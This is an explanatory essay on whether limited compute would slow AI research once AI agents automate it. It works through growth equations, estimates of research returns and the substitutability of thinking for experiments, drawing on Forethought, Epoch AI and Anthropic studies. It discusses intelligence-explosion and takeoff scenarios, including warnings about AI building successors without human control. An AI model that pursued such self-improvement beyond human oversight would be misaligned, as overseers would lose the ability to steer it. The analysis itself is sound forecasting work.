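# Does limited compute hold back AI research done by AI?

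## What does AI research need, and how could AI speed it up?

AI research and development is the scientific and engineering work that makes AI systems more capable. It includes inventing training methods, collecting data, writing the software that trains models and testing whether changes helped. Until recently people did nearly all of this work, but the companies that build the most advanced systems now hand a growing share of it to those systems. The *Technical primer* (November 2026) from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes the current division of work. AI agents, which are models that act through a computer over many steps, write and run code, repair research infrastructure and carry out experiments. In some projects they also propose and test ideas. People still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue.

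An AI system that helps build a better one might speed up the whole field, but that depends on what the research needs besides ideas. Almost every stage of AI research needs computer chips, which are expensive and in limited supply.

### From an idea to a trained model

Suppose a researcher suspects that a small change to the training method would let a language model learn more from the same text. The first steps require only thought. Someone reads the earlier work, states the hypothesis, designs a test and writes the code for it. This is cognitive labour (L), the thinking part of research, whether a person or a machine does it. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), the report of a July 2025 workshop held by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, divides this labour between the two main research jobs at AI companies. Research scientists come up with hypotheses,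 interpret unexpected results and decide which ideas should get computing power. Research engineers write the code, watch running experiments for crashes, look for bugs and build datasets.

The researcher can rarely tell whether the change works just by thinking about it, so they train some small models with it and some without, then compare their errors. The chips used for such tests are experiment compute (K). If the change reduces errors in small models, the researcher tests it on larger ones, because a gain at small size can shrink or disappear at a large one.

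*When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a 2026 project in which Anthropic gave a group of its Claude agents an open question in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The goal was to close the gap between the weak supervisor's performance alone and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers recovered about 23% of this gap in roughly a week. The agents recovered 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute. They designed every experiment themselves, though people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric. But the result did not carry over cleanly to models of the size Anthropic uses in production, and a laboratory can discover such limits only by using more compute for a larger test.

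An idea that survives testing goes into the next large training run, the long computation that produces a model for actual use. The chips used for this run are called training compute. Experiments use more of a laboratory's research chips than these runs do, according to estimates collected in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026).

The finished model needs chips again whenever someone runs it. This is inference compute. Every answer to a customer uses some, and so does every hour that an AI agent spends on research. A laboratory that gives a researcher's work to agents therefore pays for its thinking in chips, and while those chips run agents they cannot run experiments. (Data is a further input, and Cunningham and colleagues count it among the things that could hold progress back. It raises somewhat different questions from the contest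 between labour and chips.)

### Algorithmic efficiency and effective compute

Successful research of this kind raises algorithmic efficiency (A), which Cunningham and colleagues define as the inverse of the training compute required to reach a given level of capability. For example, suppose a model takes 100 days to train on 10,000 chips, and a researcher finds a method that produces an equally good model on the same chips in 50 days. The new method needs half as much compute, so A has doubled.

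The laboratory can train for less time, or it can train for the full 100 days and get a model as good as the old method would have produced in 200. Effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, measures this gain. If the laboratory also doubles its number of chips, its effective compute is four times what it was before either change.

Improvements on this scale have been common. Cunningham and colleagues report that the compute needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, at predicting text fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, which means efficiency doubled about every nine months. This rough figure is based on errors in predicting text and doesn't measure how well a model performs useful tasks. It also doesn't show that some methods save far more compute in large models than in small ones. For those methods, multiplying chips by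 efficiency is only an approximation, and a laboratory that stopped adding chips might gain less from a better method than the formula suggests.

A related tool is the scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's error from its size and the amount of data and compute used to train it. Researchers fit the formula to the results of many small training runs, then use it to estimate how a much larger run will turn out.

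### The loop

If AI agents find a method that doubles algorithmic efficiency, the laboratory can use it to train a model that matches the last one with less compute, or a better model with the same compute. If the new model also takes less compute to run, the same chips can run more agents. If it is better, each agent can do work that its predecessor couldn't. In both cases the laboratory gets more research done, and some of that research goes into finding the next method.

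The version of this loop that matters most for whether compute limits AI research is the one that runs on a fixed stock of compute. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett described it in 2025, in a passage quoted in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026). They wrote that AI researchers could improve their own algorithms, which would let the company run more AI researchers, and these would improve the algorithms further.

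In another loop, better AI brings in more revenue, which buys more chips, which help make better AI. Cunningham and colleagues include this loop in their models but expect the larger economic loops to be slower. That seems right, since chips and data centres take time to build.

### Three meanings of "recursive self-improvement"

People usually call all this recursive self-improvement, but the term causes a lot of confusion. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) complained that the field uses the same vocabulary for fundamentally different ambitions. The term can cover both a model that revises its own answer and a model that conducts AI research. Even people who mean the research loop use the term in at least three ways.

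The loosest sense of recursive self-improvement covers any case in which a model's abilities help to make better models. Researchers at METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, find that Elon Musk and Andrej Karpathy, among others, use the term this way. Recursive self-improvement in this sense is already happening, but the label is not very informative because, as Cunningham and colleagues observe, almost any technology in history has contributed to its own improvement.

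Anthropic and AISI use the phrase more strictly, only for full automation, in which an AI system designs and builds its successor without human help. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reports that the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, also used it this way when he warned a parliamentary committee about systems that could build themselves without human control. Anthropic wrote in 2026 that it had not reached full automation and that reaching it was not inevitable.

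Self-sustaining acceleration is progress that keeps speeding up with no growth in compute or human staff. Many papers call this a software intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues build their analysis on it and avoid "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term. They also distinguish it from an "intelligence explosion" in the strict mathematical sense, in which capabilities would reach infinity in finite time. Progress can speed up for a while without this happening.

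Even if AI did all AI research and that research produced better AI, progress would not necessarily keep speeding up on its own. An example with invented numbers shows why.

In a fully automated laboratory with a fixed stock of chips, progress could speed up or slow down, depending on how much more research each doubling of algorithmic efficiency takes than the last. For example, the agents might take 12 months to achieve one doubling, and each doubling might let them do twice as much research per month. If each doubling takes three times as much research as the last, the next two take 18 and 27 months, so progress slows even though no people are involved. If each takes one and a half times as much, the next two take 9 months and just under 7, so progress accelerates. The pace stays constant if each doubling takes exactly twice as much research as the last.

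Limited chips can turn the favourable case into the unfavourable one. Suppose each doubling of efficiency still takes one and a half times as much research as the last, and the agents are just as intelligent, but they now spend part of their time waiting for experiments to finish. Each doubling then raises their output by only a quarter, so the second doubling takes more than 14 months and the third more than 17.

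Full automation can also disappoint because the first AI systems able to do the whole job may do it badly. In a 2026 essay on milestones for automation, which appears in Cunningham's collection, Ajeya Cotra uses the term "adequacy" for the point at which machines can only just keep a sector producing without any people. Removing the people at that point would slow the work down. Cunningham and colleagues therefore call research automatable only when AI can make improvements at least equal to those of human researchers, at equal cost. Even then, a company might keep employing people because adoption is slow or because regulators require it.

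Progress can accelerate before research is fully automated. In the basic model of Cunningham and colleagues, a constant number of human researchers works alongside the AI, and progress can still accelerate if the feedback is strong enough. Anthropic makes a similar argument. If people only choose the direction and agents do the rest, each person steers far more research than before, which gives a large gain in speed. Whether that gain keeps growing depends on the same quantities as in the automated laboratory.

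### A short history of the idea

The mathematician I. J. Good gave the classic version of the argument in 1965. He argued that a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual task could also design better machines, so there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. His argument leaves out the possibility that each improvement is harder to find than the last, the problem that stalled the imaginary laboratory above.

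Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, popularised the phrase "recursive self-improvement" and may have coined it. Cunningham and colleagues trace it to a 2001 text of his. In a 2007 chapter he described a "seed AI", a system designed to understand and modify itself. By 2013 he was asking, in more economic terms, how much thinking ability a system gains when it uses its existing thinking ability or computing power to improve itself. He called this gain the returns on cognitive reinvestment.

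Economists had long studied how research effort turns into growth, so they already had tools for this kind of question. In a paper circulated in 2017 and published in 2019, Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones worked out conditions under which automation by AI could make economic growth accelerate. They distinguished between a growth rate that rises without limit but stays finite at every date, and output that becomes infinite in finite time. In their analysis, whether growth explodes depends on the values of certain quantities. Tom Davidson's compute-centric framework, from 2023, was an early formal model of AI takeoff, the transition from roughly human-level AI to far more capable systems.

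Early accounts of AI improving itself tended to describe a single program rewriting its own code. The essay *The Reality of Recursive Improvement* argues that this vision captured something essential but misunderstood the mechanism, and it instead describes the gradual automation of research tasks, from literature review to experiment design. A program that improved itself by reasoning alone would need little besides the machine it runs on, but an automated laboratory still has to train models to test its ideas, which takes more chips.

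### The disagreement over chips

Some researchers expect the need for compute to stop the loop early. Agents can produce many more ideas and much more code, but every idea still has to be tested, and a fixed stock of chips can run only so many tests at once. Under Amdahl's law, speeding up one part of a process helps less and less as the other parts come to take up most of the time. Some of the better algorithms may also help only in larger training runs. According to Inc. Russia, AISI's leadership warned the prime minister in a November 2026 letter that progress could speed up considerably in 2027, but also listed a shortage of computing power among the things that might slow it.

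Others expect AI systems that do research to work around the shortage. A better researcher may choose more informative experiments, learn more from each result, or rewrite the code so that a test needs fewer chips. On this view, scarce compute is one more problem for the agents to solve, and each generation is better at solving problems. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) summarizes lectures by Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency. He expects much faster gains within a year or two as AI begins to automate AI research, though in that summary he does not base the forecast on any particular claim about chips.

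In its case for rapid progress, Anthropic argues that AI may not need great research taste, because most advances come from trying things at scale and fixing what breaks. It also argues that progress depends mostly on tools and resources, which determine how many experiments a laboratory can run and how quickly. If this is right, a shortage of brilliant ideas is a smaller obstacle than it looks, but a shortage of chips is a larger one unless AI agents can find ways to learn as much from fewer experiments.

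The METR researchers, who worked on the economic models with Cunningham's group, find no overwhelming evidence for any single bottleneck and cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Toner and colleagues doubt that new data will settle the matter soon. At their workshop, people who expected fast progress saw each bottleneck as a temporary problem that better systems would fix, while people who expected slow progress assumed each newly automated task was one of the easy ones.

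## With compute held fixed, when would AI research keep speeding up?

The imaginary laboratory above sped up or slowed down depending on how much more research each doubling of efficiency took than the last. Economists describe this with an equation that replaces the invented numbers with two quantities researchers can try to estimate. The equation is easiest to follow if research needs only cognitive labour, so that the laboratory uses its chips to run AI researchers and never has to wait for an experiment. That is unrealistic, but it shows how far labour alone could sustain the feedback loop.

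### The growth equation

The economist Charles Jones published the equation in 1995 to explain how research raises the productivity of a whole economy. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, describe its later use for single technologies, including computer hardware, farming and medicine. For algorithmic efficiency it looks like this:

rate of improvement of A = constant × (research effort)^λ × A^(1−β)

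The left side is how much A rises in, say, a month. The constant only sets the units. The two exponents determine whether research keeps speeding up.

The exponent λ accounts for duplicated effort. If λ were 1, doubling the number of researchers would double the pace of progress. It is usually below 1 because some researchers chase the same idea and some have to wait for a colleague's result. Economists call this "stepping on toes". In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden set λ at 0.6, so doubling the number of researchers multiplies the pace by 2^0.6, or about 1.5, and ten times as many researchers multiply it by only about four.

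The exponent β accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Researchers can find each idea only once, and they have already used some of the easiest ones. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives two examples from AI: removing duplicated text from training data, and correcting the balance between a model's size and the amount of data it learns from.

The effect of β is clearer after dividing both sides by A, which gives the percentage growth rate:

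growth rate of A = constant × (research effort)^λ × A^(−β)

If β were zero, a team of fixed size could raise efficiency by the same percentage every year forever. Each doubling of A cuts the growth rate of efficiency by about 29% if β = 0.5, and by about 41% if β = 0.75.

So a team of fixed size slows down whenever β is above zero, and keeping the pace requires hiring. With λ = 0.6, the team must become 1.8 times as large for each doubling of efficiency if β = 0.5, and 2.4 times as large if β = 0.75. Cunningham and colleagues note that steady progress in fields from agriculture to semiconductors has likewise required ever more research effort.

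### When machines supply the labour

Now suppose that AI does all the cognitive labour on a fixed stock of chips. If doubling A lets those chips run twice as many AI researchers, research effort grows in proportion to A. A can then take the place of research effort in the equation:

growth rate of A = constant × A^λ × A^(−β) = constant × A^(λ−β)

Whether progress keeps speeding up depends on the returns to research, r, which is λ divided by β. If r is above 1, the growth rate rises as A rises, so progress keeps speeding up. If r is exactly 1, efficiency grows at a steady percentage rate. If r is below 1, the growth rate falls.

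The imaginary laboratory follows the same rule. Each doubling of A doubles its number of researchers, so its research speeds up if keeping the same pace then takes only 1.8 times as many researchers, and slows down if it takes 2.4 times as many.

With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, r is 1.2 and the exponent λ−β is 0.1, so each doubling of efficiency multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.1, raising it by about 7%. With β = 0.75, r is 0.8 and the exponent is −0.15, so each doubling lowers the growth rate by about 10%. These changes compound. If the first doubling takes 12 months, later ones take the following times.

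| Case (λ = 0.6) | 1st doubling | 2nd doubling | 6th doubling | 11th doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0.5, r = 1.2 | 12 months | 11.2 months | 8.5 months | 6 months |
| β = 0.6, r = 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| β = 0.75, r = 0.8 | 12 months | 13.3 months | 20.2 months | 33.9 months |

Ten doublings make algorithms about a thousand times as efficient. That takes about seven and a half years with r at 1.2, ten years with r at 1 and nearly seventeen with r at 0.8. The difference between acceleration and slowdown is modest at first, so someone who saw only the first two or three doublings would have trouble telling the cases apart.

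If the case with r = 1.2 continued forever, each doubling would take about 7% less time than the last, so infinitely many would fit into the first 15 years. This is an "intelligence explosion" in the strict mathematical sense. In Tadepalli's model, too, any acceleration that sustains itself leads to infinite technology at a finite date. Because no real technology can do this, Forethought assumes a ceiling on how good software can get and lets r decline towards zero as software approaches it. The basic equation is a better guide to whether progress speeds up from a given point than to where it ends.

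How strongly progress speeds up depends on the sizes of λ and β as well as on r. If r stays at 1.2 but λ is 0.3 and β is 0.25, each doubling raises the growth rate by about 3.5% instead of 7%. This is effectively Forethought's median case, because Davidson and Houlden count labour as only half of the research input, which halves the effect of extra researchers.

### Does a better algorithm really double the research force?

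The derivation assumes, for convenience, that research effort grows in proportion to A. There are reasons to think it could grow more slowly or faster than that.

A measures training efficiency, while the number of AI researchers depends on the compute needed to run a model. A method that reaches the same capability with less training often allows a smaller model, which takes less compute to run, but the two savings need not be equal. Based on work on the best balance between model size and data, Forethought estimates that a fourfold gain in training efficiency reduces the compute needed to run a model by a factor of only two to four. At the low end of that range, research effort would grow with the square root of A, and the condition for acceleration would be twice as hard to meet.

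Davidson and Houlden, however, think a laboratory does better to use the gain to train a more capable model. They estimate from small machine-learning experiments and studies of human productivity that a model trained with twice the effective compute helps research about as much as quadrupling the number of AI researchers. They call this estimate speculative.

Tadepalli objects to the translation itself. If research effort is a single quantity, enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Some number of first-year computer science students would then do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli reasonably finds this implausible. The same objection applies to large numbers of copies of a mediocre model. It is a much stronger objection to using the equation for AI systems that can't yet do every part of the job than for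 systems that can.

### How researchers estimate r

Nobody can observe λ or β directly, but the condition depends only on their ratio, and history offers a way to estimate that. Suppose efficiency has grown at a steady percentage rate for some years while research effort also grew. The extra effort pushed the growth rate up and harder ideas pulled it down. Since the rate stayed the same, the two effects must have cancelled out:

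λ × growth rate of research effort = β × growth rate of A

Rearranging gives the formula behind most of the published estimates:

r = growth rate of A ÷ growth rate of research effort

The growth rates here are in natural logarithms, so a rate of 0.69 a year means one doubling a year. In Tadepalli's own estimate, efficiency grew at a rate of 0.92, or about 2.5 times a year, and the staff of leading AI companies grew at a rate of 0.86, or about 2.4 times a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of 1.07. Each doubling of research input therefore came with slightly more than one doubling of efficiency, which is just enough to supply the next doubling of input.

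The formula assumes that efficiency grew at a steady rate. If growth was speeding up, extra research effort was more than offsetting the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, and the simple ratio understates r. If growth was slowing down, the ratio overstates r. Cunningham and colleagues consider past progress smooth enough to make the ratio a reasonable benchmark. Their approach also depends on AI researchers' work adding to efficiency in the same way people's work has, because the historical record is almost entirely about people.

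Computer chess is one of the few areas where outsiders can measure efficiency directly. Erdil and colleagues studied Stockfish, an open-source chess program that its developers updated frequently between 2013 and 2024. Newer versions need less computation to reach the same playing strength, and the reduction measures how much the software has improved. Progress was uneven, with a large jump in 2020 when the developers introduced neural networks. Their estimate of r was 0.83. Tadepalli uses the reported standard error of 0.15 to calculate a range of 0.53 to 1.12, most of it below the threshold.

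Estimates for modern AI are higher. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill of the research group Epoch AI used the number of published papers to measure research effort. Their 2025 estimates, which Tadepalli also lists, were 1.26 for computer vision and 1.89 for language models. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson compared how fast efficiency doubled in individual fields with how fast research input grew. They estimated a range of 1 to 4, without a central value, and argued that feedback loops could overcome diminishing returns.

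Davidson and Houlden reach 1.2 in their later Forethought paper through a longer series of adjustments. They start with an estimate of 1.4 for computer vision and double it to 2.8, because more efficient training also yields more capable models. They raise it to 4 to include techniques applied after the main training run, such as fine-tuning and better prompting. They then cut it to 3 because compute for experiments would no longer grow, and to 1.7 because researchers would lose the easy discoveries that each larger scale of hardware used to offer. Finally, they lower it to 1.2 to allow for returns getting worse as software improves between now and 2030.

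The result is close to their starting value only because large upward and downward adjustments nearly cancel. The upward adjustments alone would give 4, and the downward ones alone, in the same proportions, would give about 0.4. Davidson and Houlden reflect this uncertainty with a range from 0.4 to 3.6, and they estimate about a 60% chance that progress accelerates after full automation.

| Source | Evidence | Central r | Range |
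|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Tadepalli | Language models and computer vision | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Forethought, August 2025 | Computer vision, with adjustments | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Forethought, March 2025 | Efficiency trends in individual fields | None | 1–4 |

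These figures aren't fully comparable. Davidson and Houlden's 1.2 already includes a deduction for limited experiments, while the other central estimates in the table do not. Some of the ranges come from statistical fits, while Davidson and Houlden's is a factor of three on either side of their best guess. Even so, most of the central values lie a little above 1, and most of the ranges extend well below it. The estimates for chess, which is the most direct measurement, and language models, which are the most relevant case, fall on opposite sides of the threshold of 1.

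### Compute was growing too

The historical ratio is calculated as if researchers alone produced all the gains in efficiency, but they also had more and more chips during those years. Some of the gains would not have happened with a fixed stock of compute, which is the situation the condition describes.

The estimate of r depends heavily on whether experiment compute counts as part of research input. In a version by Ho and Whitfill that Tadepalli reports, compute takes about two thirds of research spending and grows 3.7 times a year, a natural-log growth rate of 1.3. OpenAI's staff grows by 0.85 a year on the same scale. Weighted by their shares of spending, the two together grow by about 1.15 a year. Dividing Tadepalli's efficiency figure of 0.92 by this combined rate, instead of by staff growth alone, lowers r from 1.07 to 0.80. The same efficiency measurements then imply that progress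 would slow down.

The return is 0.80 when labour and experiments grow together. If only labour grows, the return is below 0.80, and how far below depends on how well thinking can replace testing.

This seems to be the most serious weakness in the case for r above 1. Growing compute can only have helped past research, so it can only have raised the estimate of r, while most of the other problems could move the estimate either way.

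### How much research effort was there?

Headcount is a poor measure of research effort because, as Cunningham and colleagues point out, not all of a laboratory's staff are researchers. Some are salespeople and lawyers. If other departments grew faster than research, staff growth overstates the growth of research effort, and the estimate of r is too low.

The estimate of r also depends on whose effort is counted. The number of people at leading AI companies has more than doubled each year since late 2022, according to the figures that Tadepalli uses, but research and engineering staff across the whole sector have grown by only about 23% a year. Dividing the same efficiency growth by this slower rate would give an r of more than 4. The narrow measure is right if the companies make nearly all the useful discoveries themselves, but the broad one is closer if they rely heavily on work done elsewhere.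 Erdil and colleagues describe the same problem in chess, where the relevant researchers might be the few people who work on the best programs or everyone who works on game-playing software. In a young field, the narrow group usually grows much faster because it starts very small.

New researchers may also be less productive than existing ones, in which case doubling the staff doesn't double the effort. But since coding agents came into wide use, a growing part of research effort has come from these agents, which headcounts don't include. The dates also don't match well, because Tadepalli measures staff growth mostly since late 2022 but takes the main efficiency figure from a period between April 2024 and November 2025.

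Erdil and colleagues often could not find a measure of research effort that predicted progress significantly better than assuming that effort makes no difference (a λ of zero). Most people would still accept that effort affects progress, but the data are often too weak to show it, and even less able to show whether r is 0.9 or 1.1.

### How fast does efficiency grow?

The ratio's numerator is no more certain. Ho and colleagues (2024) analyzed 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023 and found that the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, with a confidence interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. This is equivalent to compute efficiency improving a little under threefold a year, and it is the source of the commonly used figure of 3. The estimate covers only pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text.

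Other estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collect range much more widely. Parker Whitfill and colleagues put the yearly gain from all stages of training at 3.5 times, and Ho's newer estimate for all stages, from 2026, is 10 times. Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who looked only at pretraining, found 1.5 times a year for small models and 2.5 times for the largest.

The next table shows the r that each rate would imply. One column divides the rate by staff growth of 0.86 a year, and the other divides it by the combined growth of staff and experiment compute, 1.15 a year.

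| Yearly gain in efficiency | What it covers | r, staff only | r, staff and experiment compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | Pretraining, small models | 0.47 | 0.35 |
| 2.5 times | Pretraining, largest models | 1.07 | 0.80 |
| 3 times | Pretraining | 1.28 | 0.96 |
| 3.5 times | All stages of training | 1.46 | 1.09 |
| 10 times | All stages of training | 2.68 | 2.00 |

With a gain of 10 times a year, r is well above 1 however one treats compute. Whether r is above 1 with a gain of 3 times depends on the column chosen. If researchers could settle the dispute over the yearly rate, that alone could therefore decide whether r is above 1.

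The disagreement is partly about what to count. The higher figure counts everything that makes a model better for the same training compute, including improvements to the later stages of training, which have become much more important since the period covered by the 2012 to 2023 analysis. For a laboratory trying to improve its own AI researchers, these gains are as useful as any other, so leaving them out makes r look too low. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* likewise argues that some analyses of a software intelligence explosion relied on estimates that were too conservative.

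But with the wider definition of progress, the bottom half of the ratio is too narrow a measure of effort. Epoch AI suggests that most software progress may come from better data, not new algorithms. Laboratories buy much of their data or pay people to produce it, and neither staff numbers nor chips reflect that spending. Cunningham and colleagues found almost no public estimates of it. If it grew quickly, research input grew faster than either column of the table shows, so an r of 2.68 is too high and makes acceleration look more likely than it is.

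Running costs are another measure of efficiency, and arguably the right one here, because they determine how many AI researchers a fixed stock of chips can support. The price of a given level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the benchmark and the score. Much of this comes from cheaper hardware, changes in pricing and the use of extra training to make smaller models. After removing the hardware improvements, Gundlach and colleagues found an efficiency gain of about 3.2 times a year for openly available models on a test of graduate-level science questions, with a range from 1.5 to nearly 7.

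Tadepalli gives this figure half the weight and splits the rest equally among three estimates based on training. One of the three, which counts only gains that don't depend on a model's scale, is close to zero, at about 9% a year. Leaving it out would raise Tadepalli's r from 1.07 to about 1.26. The choice of studies to average therefore changes r by more than its distance from the threshold.

In Tadepalli's simulations, whether research accelerates depends heavily on the rate of efficiency growth. The simulations draw each uncertain quantity at random from a range of plausible values, and r is above 1 in 56% of draws, close to Davidson and Houlden's 60%. Acceleration in this model also requires AI to take over new research tasks fast enough, and both conditions hold in 49% of draws. Acceleration never occurs in the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency growth, but it occurs in 85% of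 the fifth with the fastest. Knowing the true rate of efficiency growth would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, while knowing all the other quantities together would remove 24%. The companies that train the largest models could considerably narrow the range of plausible rates, because outsiders have had little reliable information about training compute since 2024.

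## Can better thinking make up for a shortage of experiments?

The condition that r must exceed 1 was derived for a hypothetical laboratory that needs only cognitive labour. In a real laboratory with a fixed stock of chips, each AI researcher gets a smaller share of the experiments as the number of researchers grows.

Researchers can make up for some of a shortage of experiments by thinking harder. They can work out on paper that an idea will fail, or pick the one experiment that would distinguish between two explanations. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily labour and experiment compute can replace each other.

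### A formula with two inputs

Economists often combine two inputs with a formula in which the elasticity of substitution is constant. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, apply it to AI research:

research effort = [γ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

K is experiment compute and L is cognitive labour, both measured relative to today, so each starts at 1. The weight γ lies between 0 and 1 and gives the importance of compute at that starting point. If γ is 0.5, 1% more compute raises research effort by 0.5%, and so does 1% more labour.

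The value of σ determines what happens when one input grows much faster than the other. If σ is zero, every experiment needs a fixed amount of thinking, so adding researchers without adding experiments achieves nothing. If σ is exactly 1, the formula simplifies to K^γ × L^(1−γ), which economists call Cobb-Douglas. If σ is above 1, enough labour could in principle keep research going without any experiments.

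The next table shows how many times research effort rises when labour grows and compute does not, with γ at 0.5.

| σ | 10 times the labour | 100 times | 1,000 times | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 2.4 | 3.7 | 4.5 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 2.9 | 7.5 | 17 | 512 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 | No limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | 266 | No limit |

A thousandfold increase in the number of researchers is a realistic case to consider. Leading AI developers now employ thousands of people. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), a single leading developer has enough compute to run the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers, once AI reaches that level at today's running costs.

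The pace of progress rises less than research effort does, because some of the effort is duplicated. With λ at 0.6, the thousandfold larger workforce would multiply the pace by about 2.5 if σ is 0.7, 8 if σ is 1 and 28 if σ is 2.

### Three conditions for acceleration

A jump in pace when machines take over is different from progress that keeps speeding up. To find the condition for the second, put the new formula for research effort into the growth equation:

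growth rate of A = constant × (research effort)^λ × A^(−β)

When AI does all the cognitive labour, L grows in proportion to A, while K stays fixed. Call s the percentage by which research effort rises when labour rises by 1%. A 1% rise in A then pushes the growth rate up by s × λ percent and pulls it down by β percent. Progress speeds up if the push is larger than the pull, which means:

s × r > 1

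At the start, s equals 1−γ. How s changes as labour accumulates depends on σ, and this gives the three conditions that Whitfill and Wu derive.

| Elasticity | What happens to s as labour grows | Condition for lasting acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| σ above 1 | Rises towards 1 | r > 1 |
| σ = 1 | Stays at 1−γ | (1−γ) × r > 1 |
| σ below 1 | Falls towards 0 | β below zero: ideas get easier to find |

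If σ is above 1, the old condition applies again, though perhaps not right away. With r at 1.2 and γ at 0.5, s starts at 0.5, so progress slows at first, then accelerates once s passes 0.83. If σ is 2, that happens when labour reaches 25 times its starting level. A laboratory that replaced thousands of people with millions of AI researchers would pass this point immediately.

The middle condition requires r to exceed 2 when γ is 0.5 and 3 when γ is two thirds, but most central estimates of r are only a little above 1. The middle case is a common modelling choice, and METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) adopts it.

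If σ is below 1, compute eventually limits research however much labour there is, and only a negative β could keep progress accelerating. Whitfill and Wu consider a negative β fairly implausible, because it would also let a human team of constant size make ever faster progress without help from AI.

Tadepalli leaves experiment compute out of the model, so the 49% of simulations that ended in acceleration take no account of this limit. (The σ in that model is the task elasticity, which measures how easily output on one research task replaces output on another.)

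### How much room a limit leaves

A limit on acceleration can still allow a large speed-up. With σ below 1, the exponent on L in the formula is negative, so the labour term shrinks towards zero as labour grows. Only the compute term remains, and research effort can rise at most by this factor:

γ^(−σ/(1−σ))

The ceiling depends heavily on both σ and γ. In the next table, λ is again 0.6.

| σ | Maximum effort, γ = 0.5 | Maximum pace, γ = 0.5 | Maximum effort, γ = 2/3 | Maximum pace, γ = 2/3 |
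|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| 0.7 | 5 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 1.8 |
| 0.8 | 16 | 5.3 | 5.1 | 2.6 |
| 0.9 | 512 | 42 | 38 | 8.9 |

The figure of 512 is not a forecast, since with σ at 0.9, reaching even half of it would take about seven billion times today's labour. For any workforce that a laboratory could run, raising σ from 0.9 to 1 makes much less difference than lowering it from 0.9 to 0.7.

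A laboratory at its ceiling doesn't keep its higher pace, because ideas still get harder to find. If σ is 0.7, γ is 0.5 and β is 0.5, and the laboratory gets unlimited labour overnight, its pace rises to 2.6 times its original level and then declines, returning to that level when algorithms are about seven times as efficient. If efficiency was tripling every year before the change, this sevenfold gain takes about 14 months, instead of 21 at the old pace.

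If σ is below 1, progress can also accelerate for a while and then stop, because s starts at 1−γ and falls only later. Cunningham and colleagues expect their elasticities to decline in this way and think even a temporary acceleration would be notable.

### Evidence from four AI companies

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from how AI companies spend money. A company that wants a certain amount of research at the lowest cost will shift towards whichever input becomes cheaper. If labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to compute, the formula implies that the company will use about σ percent more compute per employee. So σ is the slope of a line relating compute per employee to relative prices.

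Their data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 and contain 27 observations, each for one company in one year. Headcounts came from the company database PitchBook, which doesn't separate researchers from other staff. They took wages from the financial accounts of DeepMind and OpenAI where they could, and otherwise from job advertisements and salary websites. The price of compute came from chip rental rates, and the amount of training compute from Epoch AI's database of notable models. They assumed that AI did no research before 2025.

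They estimated σ at 2.58 (standard error 0.34) with raw compute as the second input. On this estimate, labour can easily replace experiments, and lasting acceleration needs only an r above 1.

But a gain in a small model can disappear in a large one, so useful tests may have to grow along with the models that companies release. In a second version, Whitfill and Wu therefore replaced raw compute with the number of near-frontier experiments, meaning tests close in size to the largest training runs. They calculated this number by dividing research compute by training compute. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. The formula doesn't allow a negative σ, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra thinking is useless without extra experiments.

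The two results differ because compute became cheaper while near-frontier experiments became more expensive. As chips became much cheaper relative to wages, the companies bought so much more compute that wages fell as a share of their costs, which is what happens when compute can replace labour. But training runs grew faster than the price of compute fell. If compute becomes ten times cheaper while training runs become a hundred times larger, a test at 1% of the size of a training run costs ten times as much as before. Companies that spend a growing share of their budgets on experiments that are getting more expensive probably can't do without them.

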